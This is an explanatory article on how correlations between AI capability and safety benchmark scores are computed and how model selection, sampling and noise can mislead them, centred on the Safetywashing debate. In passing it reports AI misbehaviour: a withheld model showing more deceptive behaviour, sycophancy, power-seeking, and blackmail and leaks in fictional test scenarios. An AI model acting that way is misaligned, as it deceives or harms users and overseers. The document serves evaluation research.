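# Sampling and selection bias in AI evaluation suites, and misleading correlations between capability and safety scores

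## What a correlation between capability and safety scores is computed from

Researchers and developers assess AI models, especially large language models (programs trained to predict and produce text), with standard tests called benchmarks. Each benchmark has a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluation suite is a collection of benchmarks reported or analysed together. Many benchmarks measure capability, such as knowledge, mathematics or programming. Others are meant to measure safety, for example whether a model refuses to help with a crime. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and wrote that capability benchmarks measure how well a model performs, while safety benchmarks measure its potential to cause harm.

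Researchers usually measure how closely capability and safety scores move together with a number called the capability correlation. It is the correlation, across a set of models, between a score for general ability and a score on one safety benchmark. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the makers of future safety benchmarks report it, because a developer could otherwise pass off a gain in capability as a gain in safety. The correlation depends on which models are included and how general ability is scored, as well as on the safety benchmark itself.

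### The score table

The correlation is computed from a table with one row for each model in the panel and one column per benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes such a table for 18 models released in 2024 and 2025, and six of its rows appear below. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. AgentHarm tests whether a model with access to software tools carries out harmful multi-step tasks, and InjecAgent tests whether such a model obeys hostile instructions planted in the material it reads. The R-Judge column gives the share of harmless activity records that the model correctly judges harmless. The safety columns run from 0 to 1, and higher means safer.

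| Model | GPQA (%) | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 33.3 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| o3-mini | 77.2 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-Large | 44.0 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst R-Judge score, so which model counts as safest depends on the benchmark. The analyst also chooses whether a higher score means a safer model. AgentHarm's scorer measures how much of each harmful task the model completed, and Wang and colleagues subtracted that figure from one. Without the subtraction, every correlation with AgentHarm scores would change sign.

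Real tables also have missing scores. Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models, but AgentHarm works only with models that have built-in tool use, which left 19. One of those produced too many unreadable verdicts on R-Judge. A correlation can use only the rows with both scores, so the panel depends partly on which models could be scored on both tests.

Researchers then merge several capability columns into one capability score. Wang and colleagues averaged standardised results on GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ren and colleagues used a weighted sum, with weights from principal component analysis.

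### Computing the correlation by hand

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how nearly the points on a plot of two scores fall on a straight line. For each model, take the distance of its capability score x from the panel's average and the distance of its safety score y from the average, and multiply the two. The sum of these products, divided by a term for the spread of each score, gives a number between −1 and +1:

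r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores. Where no two models tie, it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here is an invented panel of six, with rank 1 for the lowest score.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Capability rank | Safety rank | d | d² |
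|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 40 | 55 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 50 | 75 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 60 | 70 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 100 | 80 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. Pearson's r is almost the same, at 1,450/√(4,000 × 700) = 0.87.

Now suppose that model F scores 20 on the safety test instead of 80. It drops from first place to last, the other five each move up a rank, and the squared differences add up to 34. Spearman's ρ falls to 0.03. Pearson's r falls much further, to −0.56, because F's capability is far from the average, so its product dominates the sum. Changing one score has turned a strong positive correlation into almost none by Spearman's measure and a clear trade-off by Pearson's.

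Ren and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both report the rank correlation ρ. It suits benchmark scores because ten points on one test may not mean the same as ten on another, and because it limits the effect of outliers. However, ρ ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so two models a tenth of a point apart count as a full rank apart, even when that difference is noise.

### Four samples behind one number

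Each score in the table summarises a sample of answers to a sample of questions, and the table covers a sample of benchmarks and models.

Repeated runs are the simplest case. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. The population is clearly defined as every answer the model would give to that prompt at those settings, and an evaluator can draw from it as often as the budget allows. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives results for three runs of each model on each benchmark. Almost 90% of these results varied by less than one point. Results on small benchmarks varied most, and on one with 100 questions the standard deviation between runs reached 4.2 points. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark, so readers cannot tell how much of the variation in their table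 comes from random differences between runs.

It is harder to say what population the questions are sampled from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes treating them as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of similar questions. If a model gets a share s of n independent questions right, the standard error of that share is √(s(1 − s)/n). With 100 questions and a score of 50%, this is 5 percentage points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) uses the same case to show that a model with 52 correct answers is not reliably better than one with 50, even if each model would give exactly the same answers when run again.

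Related questions make a score less precise. The 2,500 items in the mathematics benchmark MGSM are 250 questions, each in several languages. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for a real model rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Comparing two models question by question cancels much of the noise. For HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 questions, Sida Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at about 11 points without this pairing, and between 2 and 4 points if the analyst uses it and averages over repeated answers.

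Whether any of this applies depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A fixed list of questions can be the proper target, as in a driving test whose questions are public. Safety tests are rarely like that, since evaluators usually want to know whether a model refuses harmful requests in general, not just 44 particular ones.

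The super-population is also an assumption made for convenience, since benchmark authors write or collect questions rather than drawing them at random from a list of all possible ones. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) points out that a trait such as mathematical reasoning can appear in endlessly many situations, so no set of items, however large, can be proved to represent it. The standard error accounts for random variation in which questions are drawn, but not for the omission of questions that nobody thought to write.

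The same gap exists among benchmarks, and it is wide for safety. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for known risks with predetermined triggers, and two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. A random sample of existing safety benchmarks would therefore represent what researchers have found convenient to test. A benchmark's label is little help in choosing a typical one. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) analyses 56 benchmarks and compares how tests with the same label rank the same models. Capability tests that share a label agree consistently, but correlations among tests labelled refusal, bias or safety detection are often near or below zero. This may be because "bias" covers several different things, but a capability correlation computed for one bias benchmark still need not hold for another.

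### Why "all models" has no obvious population

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) doubts that language models form a population that can be sampled the way a pollster samples voters from an electoral roll. Developers may release only the models that do well in internal tests, the set of available models changes quickly, and developers choose each model's size, which strongly affects most of its scores.

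Released models seem like the natural population to use because they can be listed, but many are near-copies of one another. Kearns describes a study by Ilić and Gignac that started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones, partly by subjective criteria. If a popular model has two hundred slightly altered descendants, it is unclear whether to count it once or two hundred times, and the correlation will depend on that choice.

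Developers train more models than they release, and the ones they hold back are not a random sample. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that OpenAI held back a finished model after it showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. A panel of released models omits that model because of how it behaved, and outsiders have no list of such cases.

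A claim about AI in general would apply to all the models that developers could train, including next year's. Nobody can sample from those models without first deciding how common each size, training method and safety procedure should be, and those decisions would largely determine the correlation.

The defensible approach is to name the models and limit claims to them. Wang and colleagues present their comparisons between benchmarks as descriptions of a fixed set of models, not as tests about a population. They also warn that a margin of error covers only the uncertainty from what the analyst resampled. An interval computed by resampling questions leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models, and one computed by resampling developers leaves out measurement error in the scores.

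### Four ways a correlation can mislead

Chance is the most familiar explanation for a strong correlation between unrelated scores. A safety test can rank six models in 720 different orders. Twelve of these orders have a ρ of at least 0.89 with any given capability ranking, and another twelve have a ρ of −0.89 or lower. A researcher who checks thirty safety tests unrelated to capability should therefore expect about one correlation, positive or negative, as strong as the one in the invented panel.

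Selection can produce a correlation even in a large sample. Suppose food quality and views are unrelated across a town's restaurants, but a guidebook lists only those with superb food or a superb view. Among the listed restaurants, those with better views will tend to have worse food. Statisticians call inclusion in the guidebook a collider, a variable that both qualities influence. A panel of models selected for being either very capable or very safe would show the same false trade-off.

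When two variables share a common cause, the correlation between them can hold among all the cases, and the only mistake is to conclude that one affects the other. For example, children with bigger feet read better because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling. Among models, release date may have the same effect as age. Newer models may have had both more computing power and more safety training, in which case their capability and safety scores would rise together even if neither affected the other.

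Capability and safety scores can correlate because the two tests measure some of the same skills. A history exam built on long, difficult passages will correlate with a reading exam, because slow readers lose marks on both, however much history they know. Similarly, a safety test with intricate scenarios measures comprehension as well as conduct. Shorter, plainer scenarios would weaken this correlation even if the models stayed the same.

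Only chance yields to a larger panel. Five hundred models chosen by a distorting rule give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### Three claims that rest on the same number

Researchers draw different kinds of conclusions from the capability correlation, sometimes within one paper. Ren and colleagues take a high value as a sign that a safety benchmark probably measures capability, and a negative value to mean that models become less safe as they become more capable. They also suggest that improving general capabilities alone can raise scores on many safety benchmarks.

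Kearns sets out standard checks from psychology that can help show whether a safety test measures ability. Tests of the same trait should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely than tests of different traits do (discriminant validity). An honesty benchmark that correlates with mathematics scores as closely as with other honesty benchmarks fails the second check. Wang and colleagues report encouraging evidence on the first. Across 19 models, AgentHarm correlated at +0.72 with a separate test of harmful compliance after they adjusted for knowledge, though the interval ran from +0.17 to +0.97. Federiakin describes a stricter standard, which requires showing that the trait causes the scores. For a safety test, this could mean rewriting the items to require less knowledge while keeping the ethical choice the same, and seeing whether weaker models then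 score as well as stronger ones.

A high correlation between capability and safety scores does not support the claim that more capable models behave more safely if the safety test only measures ability. The claim needs a stated population of models and a safety test that predicts behaviour in use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that a measured harm rate depends on the model, how testers tried to provoke harm, and the scoring rule, so the test inputs must resemble what the model will meet in deployment. The claim must also name the behaviour. In the panel of Wang and colleagues, models with more knowledge did better at customer-service tasks (+0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

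The third claim, that raising a model's capability makes its safety rise or fall, is causal. A table of finished models from different companies cannot establish it, because those models differ in size, data, date and safety training all at once. Direct evidence would come from training several versions of one model further, with more computing power or data for some and the same safety training for all. In a table of finished models, a positive correlation could arise just because the companies with the largest models also spend the most on safety. A correlation near zero could appear even if added capability reduced safety, because that spending could offset the reduction.

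## The argument that many safety benchmarks measure general capability

Researchers were already debating whether scores on some safety tests simply rise with a model's size and training when Ren and colleagues published *Safetywashing*. The paper tested dozens of language models on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. Most of the paper's twelve researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Adam Scholl had published a forum post called "Safetywashing" in July 2022. His post started from greenwashing, in which a company misleadingly presents itself or its products as friendlier to the environment than they are. Ren and colleagues were concerned with the narrower case of a developer presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A developer can do this whenever a more capable model automatically scores higher on a safety test.

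adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summed up the result for readers of the forum LessWrong, where Adam Khoja, one of the researchers, writes as adamk. Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with general capability. The models in their panels date from 2023 and the first half of 2024, so the numbers below are history. The method and the reasoning are still in use.

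### How the method works

The models include base models, which have only learned to continue text, and chat models. Developers make chat models by training base models further to follow instructions and often to refuse harmful requests. Ren and colleagues analysed the two groups separately because this further training can change how safety scores vary with capability.

The calculation starts from a table A with n models in the rows and m capability benchmarks in the columns. Because the benchmarks have different scales, the researchers standardise each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 1 then means that a model scored one standard deviation above the average on that benchmark.

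They then need weights for combining the columns. A plain average would count every benchmark equally, whereas principal component analysis gives more weight to benchmarks that agree with the others. The researchers calculate the correlation between every pair of capability benchmarks, arrange these correlations in a matrix C, and look for the weights v that satisfy

Cv = λv

with the largest possible λ. Each model's capability score is the weighted sum of its standardised results, or Av for the whole panel. The ratio λ/m is the share of the variation in benchmark results that this single score accounts for.

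Suppose a suite has three capability benchmarks. The first two correlate with each other at 0.8, and each correlates with the third at 0.4. The weights are then 0.63, 0.63 and 0.46, and λ is 2.09, so the capability score accounts for 70% of the variation. A model one standard deviation above average on all three tests scores 1.72. The third test has the smallest weight because it correlates less with the others, not because it matters less. A suite with five arithmetic tests and one reading test would produce a capability score that mostly reflected arithmetic.

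Finally, the researchers calculate Spearman's rank correlation ρ between the capability score and each safety score. They intend a positive value to mean that more capable models look safer. They also fill the matrix C with rank correlations. Khoja suspected that a plain average of the capability benchmarks would have given much the same results.

The capability score closely follows the amount of computing power used in training. Ren and colleagues estimated that amount as six times the number of a model's parameters times the number of tokens in its training data. The logarithm of this estimate correlated with the capability score at 0.96 in both groups.

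The conference version of the study sets no numerical threshold for a high correlation. The researchers describe values between 0.46 and 0.55 on one benchmark as moderate, bias tests with values up to 0.40 as weakly correlated, and an ethics test at 0.80 as highly correlated. These labels are less distinct than they appear because the sample has only 22 chat models. Under the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about zero to 0.7 for a correlation of 0.40, and about 0.56 to 0.92 for a correlation of 0.80. These intervals also assume that the models are independent, but seven of the 22 belong to the Qwen1.5 family.

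### Two versions with different answers

The study has two versions. The preprint, revised in December 2024, combines 12 benchmarks into a capability score for 27 base models and 26 chat models. This score accounts for 78.3% of the variation among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, uses 14 capability benchmarks, 24 base models and 22 chat models, and its corresponding figures are 72% and 71%.

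The preprint includes all 22 chat models from the conference version and also includes Mixtral 8x22B, DBRX, Falcon 180B and the smallest Qwen1.5 model. These four rank first, third, sixth and last on the preprint's capability score, so its panel extends the capability range at both ends.

The table compares correlations for chat models. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, and ETHICS tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations. WMDP tests knowledge useful for building weapons or attacking computer systems, with the score inverted so that knowing less counts as safer. The sycophancy test checks whether a model tells users what they want to hear. The MITRE part of CyberSecEval 2 measures refusals to help with cyberattacks, and the ambiguous part of BBQ tests for social stereotypes when the text does not give the answer. MACHIAVELLI measures power-seeking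 in text-based games, and HarmBench consists of requests for harmful material.

| Safety test | Preprint, 26 chat models | Conference version, 22 chat models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | +0.81 | +0.83 |
| ETHICS | +0.82 | +0.80 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | −0.86 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.73 |
| CyberSecEval 2, MITRE | +0.40 | +0.55 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | −0.37 | +0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI, power | −0.46 | +0.46 |
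| HarmBench, direct requests, "harmful" category | +0.07 | +0.08 or +0.24 |

The strongest correlations barely change between the preprint and the conference version, but two others switch sign. For example, power-seeking in MACHIAVELLI increases with model capability in the preprint but decreases in the conference version.

The four additional models cannot by themselves explain either reversal. If the other 22 models kept their order, adding any four models could lower the MACHIAVELLI correlation from +0.46 to no less than about −0.12, and the BBQ correlation from +0.29 to no less than about −0.22. Something in the scoring or the test set-up must also have changed. For MACHIAVELLI, the researchers probably reversed which direction counts as safer, since the correlations for the benchmark's other two scores also have opposite signs and nearly the same size in the two versions (−0.50 and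 +0.48 for one score, −0.53 and +0.55 for the other).

HarmBench has two values in the last column because a plot and a table in the conference version disagree. The plot gives +0.08 for chat models and −0.51 for base models, while the table gives +0.24 and −0.42 for the same category. These discrepancies are much smaller than the difference between base and chat models. More capable base models produced the harmful material more often, but this relationship had largely disappeared among chat models. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the chat models' additional training.

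The researchers also changed which tests they counted as safety benchmarks between the preprint and the conference version. In the preprint, they counted GPQA, the graduate-level science test, as a benchmark for scalable oversight, which means supervising models that know more than their supervisors. GPQA's correlation with the capability score there was 0.78. In the conference version, GPQA is one of the capability benchmarks that make up the score. The preprint's alignment tests include MT-Bench, which grades the quality of chat answers and has a correlation of 0.79, but the conference version omits it. The share of "safety benchmarks" that correlate highly with capability therefore depends on which tests the researchers place in that category.

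Summaries of the study made stronger claims. The conference's online programme lists the paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues as *Quantifying the Bitter Lesson*, with a subtitle stating that safety benchmarks measure capabilities "instead of safety". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #45*, which reviewed the organisation's work in 2024, described most language-model benchmarks as highly correlated with general capability, "even safety benchmarks". Neither summary mentions the tests with weak or negative correlations.

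### What the sensitivity analysis tested

The conference version refers readers to an appendix on how robust the method is to different choices of models and benchmarks. In that appendix, Ren and colleagues remove one capability benchmark at a time and recalculate the capability scores, but they do not remove any models.

They measure the effect with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible. For base models, removing MATH, MMLU or GPQA had a small effect, and no benchmark had a larger one. For chat models, removing any one of six benchmarks had a small effect, and removing BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, had a medium one.

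The scores of individual models sometimes changed much more. Removing MATH changed the scores of Falcon-40B and Gemma-7B by a far larger percentage than those of other base models. The percentages may exaggerate the difference, because standardised scores centre on zero, so a small shift can double the score of a model near the average.

This analysis shows that the capability scores are fairly stable, but Ren and colleagues did not recalculate the safety correlations after each removal. They came closer in another appendix, where they split the capability benchmarks into mathematics, knowledge and common sense, and correlated the safety tests with each group.

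| Safety test | Mathematics | Knowledge | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with typos and rewording) | +0.37 | +0.71 | +0.60 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | +0.31 | −0.02 | +0.36 |
| ETHICS | +0.62 | +0.83 | +0.85 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.69 | −0.58 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | −0.69 | −0.95 | −0.79 |

The results for sycophancy hardly depend on which kind of capability is measured. AdvGLUE, however, looks much more like a capability test when its scores are compared with knowledge scores than with mathematics scores. Reporting only one capability score hides this difference.

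### Does a high correlation show that a test measures ability?

Ren and colleagues use the correlations to argue for a change in research priorities, and each step of their argument needs its own support. They reason that a high correlation suggests a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability, in which case a higher score on it is not progress in safety. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on safety problems that do not improve with capability.

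Calibration provides the best evidence for the first step. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. A common measure called the Brier score averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower scores are better. If c is the model's confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct, the score splits into two parts:

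Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Only the first part measures calibration, while the second mostly reflects accuracy. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is always 100% confident and right 90% of the time is less well calibrated but gets a better (lower) score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

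The preprint's results fit this analysis. Among chat models, calibration measured by the Brier score correlated with accuracy on MMLU at 0.96. When the researchers used a measure based only on the first part, the correlation fell to 0.20. Because ability enters the Brier score through its formula, the conclusion does not depend on the correlation alone. The conference version, however, describes Brier scores as getting slightly worse with capability, perhaps because the researchers again confused the direction of a score.

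A test can measure ability without being useful for safetywashing, which requires a strong positive correlation with capability. WMDP scores, for example, correlate with the knowledge benchmarks at between −0.93 and −0.96, so they depend very strongly on a model's knowledge. But a developer cannot use them to present a more capable model as safer, because additional knowledge lowers the score.

Safety scores can also correlate with capability even when the benchmark doesn't measure capability. Commenting on the post by adamk and colleagues, shash42 objected that the correlation describes past progress in AI more than it describes the benchmark. Release date could be the common cause, since more capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety research to draw on.

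The same reader predicted that WMDP correlations would turn positive if developers of future models used unlearning, a technique that removes particular knowledge from a model. For example, in an invented panel of six models, the WMDP score falls as capability rises, so ρ is −1. The developers of the two most capable models then apply unlearning, which moves those models to the top of the safety ranking, with the most capable first. The other four keep their order, and ρ becomes +0.43, even though the benchmark's questions have not changed. shash42 warned that, for the same reason, researchers could make a benchmark's correlation look lower by choosing more models with safety interventions.

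Khoja agreed that a correlation does not establish an intrinsic or causal link, and that it depends on which models and capability benchmarks are used. He defended using correlations as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow. He also thought the method makes most sense within one class of models, such as chat models, or even one model family.

This reply is reasonable, but it means accepting that the first step does not hold in general. If the correlation does not show what a benchmark measures, a high correlation is only a reason to investigate further, for example by examining the scoring formula, as with calibration. Restricting the analysis to chat models also solves only part of the problem, because developers differ in how much safety training they give their chat models.

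### Is a gain that comes with capability a gain in safety?

Even if a test measures general capability, that capability may matter for safety. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people, whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger training run. Ren and colleagues accept this in the conference version of their paper, and describe a strong correlation between capability and a meaningful safety measure as a good outcome, because scaling may largely solve the problem.

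The second step is therefore more convincing as a claim about what deserves credit for the gain. A developer should not attribute the gain to its safety work if any model of that size would have shown it. The preprint adds that greater capability can reduce one risk while increasing another. A more capable model may give more truthful answers and also know more about biological weapons, so reporting only the first result gives a misleading picture of overall safety.

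The size of the gain matters too, and a correlation does not show it. The username nostalgebraist belongs to another reader of the post, who asked what the researchers meant by "slope", a term that appeared in a diagram of the method without a definition. If it means the slope b of a regression line, then

b = r × (standard deviation of safety scores) / (standard deviation of capability scores)

Once the correlation r is known, the slope adds information only about how widely the two scores vary. The reader suggested reporting the variation in safety scores directly, or reporting only the slope, because safetywashing requires a score that rises a lot with capability.

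For example, suppose two safety tests both correlate with capability at 0.9. Scores range from 40 to 90 on the first and from 70 to 72 on the second. A developer could advertise a large improvement on the first test, but not the second, just by training a more capable model. A safety technique that added five points would stand out on the second test but could easily go unnoticed on the first.

Khoja agreed that the variation between models was a more natural way to make the point. He added that a narrow range of scores can also have causes unrelated to the quality of the benchmark. If a test is so easy that every model gets almost full marks, the range is narrow and no safety technique could improve the scores much.

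### Should research follow the low correlations?

The final step draws on "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI methods that make good use of growing computing power overtake methods that do not. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should leave aside problems that larger models will solve anyway and work on those that will remain.

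The paper recommends that new safety benchmarks have a low correlation with capability, but that new safety techniques raise that correlation. These recommendations are compatible if researchers first find a problem that scaling does not solve, then develop a form of training that makes models improve on it with scale. The paper's example is training on human feedback, which it credits with making larger models less toxic. A high correlation can therefore be a sign of success, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell whether a benchmark always measured ability or safety researchers have made progress on it.

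A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good either. Ren and colleagues warn that it may result from flaws in the dataset, such as too few questions to detect small changes, or from a test that measures something else. Random scores would have a correlation of about zero with capability, and smaller amounts of noise also weaken the correlation. Suppose a safety trait truly correlates with capability at 0.8, but only a quarter of the variance in the safety scores reflects real differences between models. If the capability scores are accurate, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4, which the researchers would probably call weak. Choosing problems by this correlation alone would therefore favour those with unreliable tests.

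The advice also requires researchers to forecast which problems will remain in future models. The evidence for such a forecast was limited, because the main analysis included only models with publicly available weights. GPT-4o, a closed model tested separately, had a clearly higher capability score than any of them. adamk and colleagues acknowledged that correlations could change as capabilities improve. TruthfulQA had been less correlated with scale among weaker models, and they thought sycophancy might change in the same way. Among the newer models that Wang and colleagues tested, the correlation with knowledge was still positive for some behaviours and negative for others.

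A simpler way to prevent safetywashing is to compare safety techniques on the same model. General capability then stays roughly constant, so even a benchmark that correlates strongly with it can show whether a technique works. The preprint rejects this option as too weak because researchers easily ignore such rules in later work. In its example, early research on how well models handle corrupted inputs proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later studies drifted towards tests that correlate more closely with it. The preprint gives a similar warning about the questions in the bias benchmark BBQ for which the text supplies the answer. BBQ includes these questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, and scores on them have a 0.77 correlation with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported these scores as a safety result for its Gemma models.

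The case for uncorrelated benchmarks therefore depends partly on how researchers and developers will behave, which correlations cannot show. It also applies only to benchmarks where researchers try to raise scores. adamk and colleagues exclude diagnostic tests, which check whether a model has reached a certain level of capability. A test for dangerous knowledge should correlate strongly with general knowledge if more knowledgeable models really are more dangerous.

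## How the choice of models changes the correlation

Most correlations between capability and safety scores rest on a few dozen models at most, and panels of that size leave a lot of room for chance. If two tests have nothing to do with each other, then whatever order the models take on one test, every order on the other is equally likely. Averaged over all these orders, Spearman's ρ is zero, and its standard error is

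1/√(n − 1)

where n is the number of models. The last column of the table shows how far from zero ρ must be before unrelated tests would produce it no more than 5% of the time.

| Models | Standard error of ρ | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.41 | ±0.79 |
| 9 | 0.35 | ±0.70 |
| 18 | 0.24 | ±0.47 |
| 20 | 0.23 | ±0.45 |
| 40 | 0.16 | ±0.31 |

Precision improves slowly as the panel grows. A standard error of 0.1 requires 101 models, several times as many as most of the panels described below contain.

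Studies that use few models can also miss real relationships. Wang and colleagues calculated that a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62. For a true correlation of 0.4, the chance is only about 35%.

### A trade-off that disappeared with more models

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in their own audit. They reran four benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) using each benchmark's official code. Their 22 models came from nine developers: six from OpenAI, three each from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team, two each from DeepSeek and Amazon, and one each from Anthropic, Google and Cohere.

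The correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm scores was −0.64 early in the audit, when seven models had both scores, but +0.02 with 18 models. Specificity is the score on harmless records; R-Judge's headline score has a separate flaw. The early result suggested a plausible trade-off, since training a model to refuse harmful tasks might also make it more likely to judge harmless ones unsafe. Three other ways of scoring R-Judge also failed to reproduce the trade-off, with correlations of −0.05, −0.09 and −0.29.

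The early result was weak evidence. Seven models can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and 700 of those give a ρ at least as far from zero as −0.64, so two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation this strong about one time in seven. The audit also compared three benchmarks on these models, which makes three pairs. If all three pairs were unrelated, the chance that at least one would show a correlation this strong is roughly one in three.

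In the published scores, the correlation can change a lot depending on which seven models a researcher tests. The two panels below come from the same 18 models and have no model in common.

| Panel A | R-Judge | AgentHarm | Panel B | R-Judge | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.89 | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.11 | 0.78 | Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.24 |
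| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.40 | 0.81 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.47 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.76 | 0.51 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.42 | Nova-Lite | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.80 | 0.35 | o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The correlation is −0.93 in panel A and +0.89 in panel B. Only deliberate selection is likely to produce panels this extreme, but random panels can also be misleading. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Unrelated tests would produce almost the same share by chance, because 1,344 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven models, or 27%, reach that level.

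The early result disappeared with more models, and noise from the questions cannot explain this instability. When Wang and colleagues resampled the questions in each benchmark, the new rankings of the models agreed with the original ones at 0.99 for R-Judge specificity and 0.97 for AgentHarm. More questions would therefore have made little difference to the early result.

The later figure of +0.02 is also uncertain. Even if the 18 models were independent, its 95% interval would run from about −0.45 to +0.48. Leaving out one developer's models at a time produced estimates from −0.22 to +0.39.

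Another early correlation in the audit, between R-Judge specificity and MMLU, fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20. Chance is a less convincing explanation here, because nine models would show a correlation of 0.85 between unrelated tests less than 1% of the time. The first nine models may have differed systematically from the later ones. Wang and colleagues also replaced developers' published MMLU results with their own measurements, which may explain part of the fall.

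### Expanding the panel to 40 models

The correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks came from 21 models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model made 100 decisions in the fictional scenarios. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues added 19 models to see whether the correlation held.

They did so in two stages and planned the second after seeing the results of the first. The table gives the correlation between capability and avoidance for each group. They rescaled the capability scores for the larger panel, which slightly changes the original correlation.

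| Models | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.45 |
| Added in the first stage | 6 | +0.54 |
| Added in the second stage | 13 | +0.01 |
| All added models | 19 | +0.07 |
| Everything together | 40 | −0.16 |

The correlation moved from −0.44 to −0.16, but the data do not establish that newer models follow a different pattern. Wang and colleagues estimated the change at +0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to +0.78, so there may have been no real change. Before the second stage, they had predicted that the combined panel would show a correlation between −0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The estimate fell in the predicted range, but its interval, from −0.54 to +0.22, included −0.44.

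The combined figure is also not an independent test, because it includes the 21 models that prompted the question. A different mix of developers alone does not explain the change in the correlation. Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the expanded panel, each with the same number of models per developer as the original set, and the median correlation across these sets was −0.17.

The researchers also tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The correlation between capability and this resistance rose from +0.08 with 21 models to +0.34 with 41. The interval for the second figure, +0.03 to +0.60, excludes zero, but the interval for the increase, −0.14 to +0.69, includes it. A correlation can be statistically distinguishable from zero in a large set of models and not in a small one even when the underlying correlation is the same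 in both.

Wang and colleagues call all of these analyses exploratory. They wrote down their plans before each stage, but nobody outside the project can verify the dates. They ran each model only once, so their intervals don't account for variation between runs.

### Related models count for less than their number

The standard errors above assume that the models are independent. Models from one developer often share training data, methods and safety policies, so testing a fifth model from the same developer may add little information.

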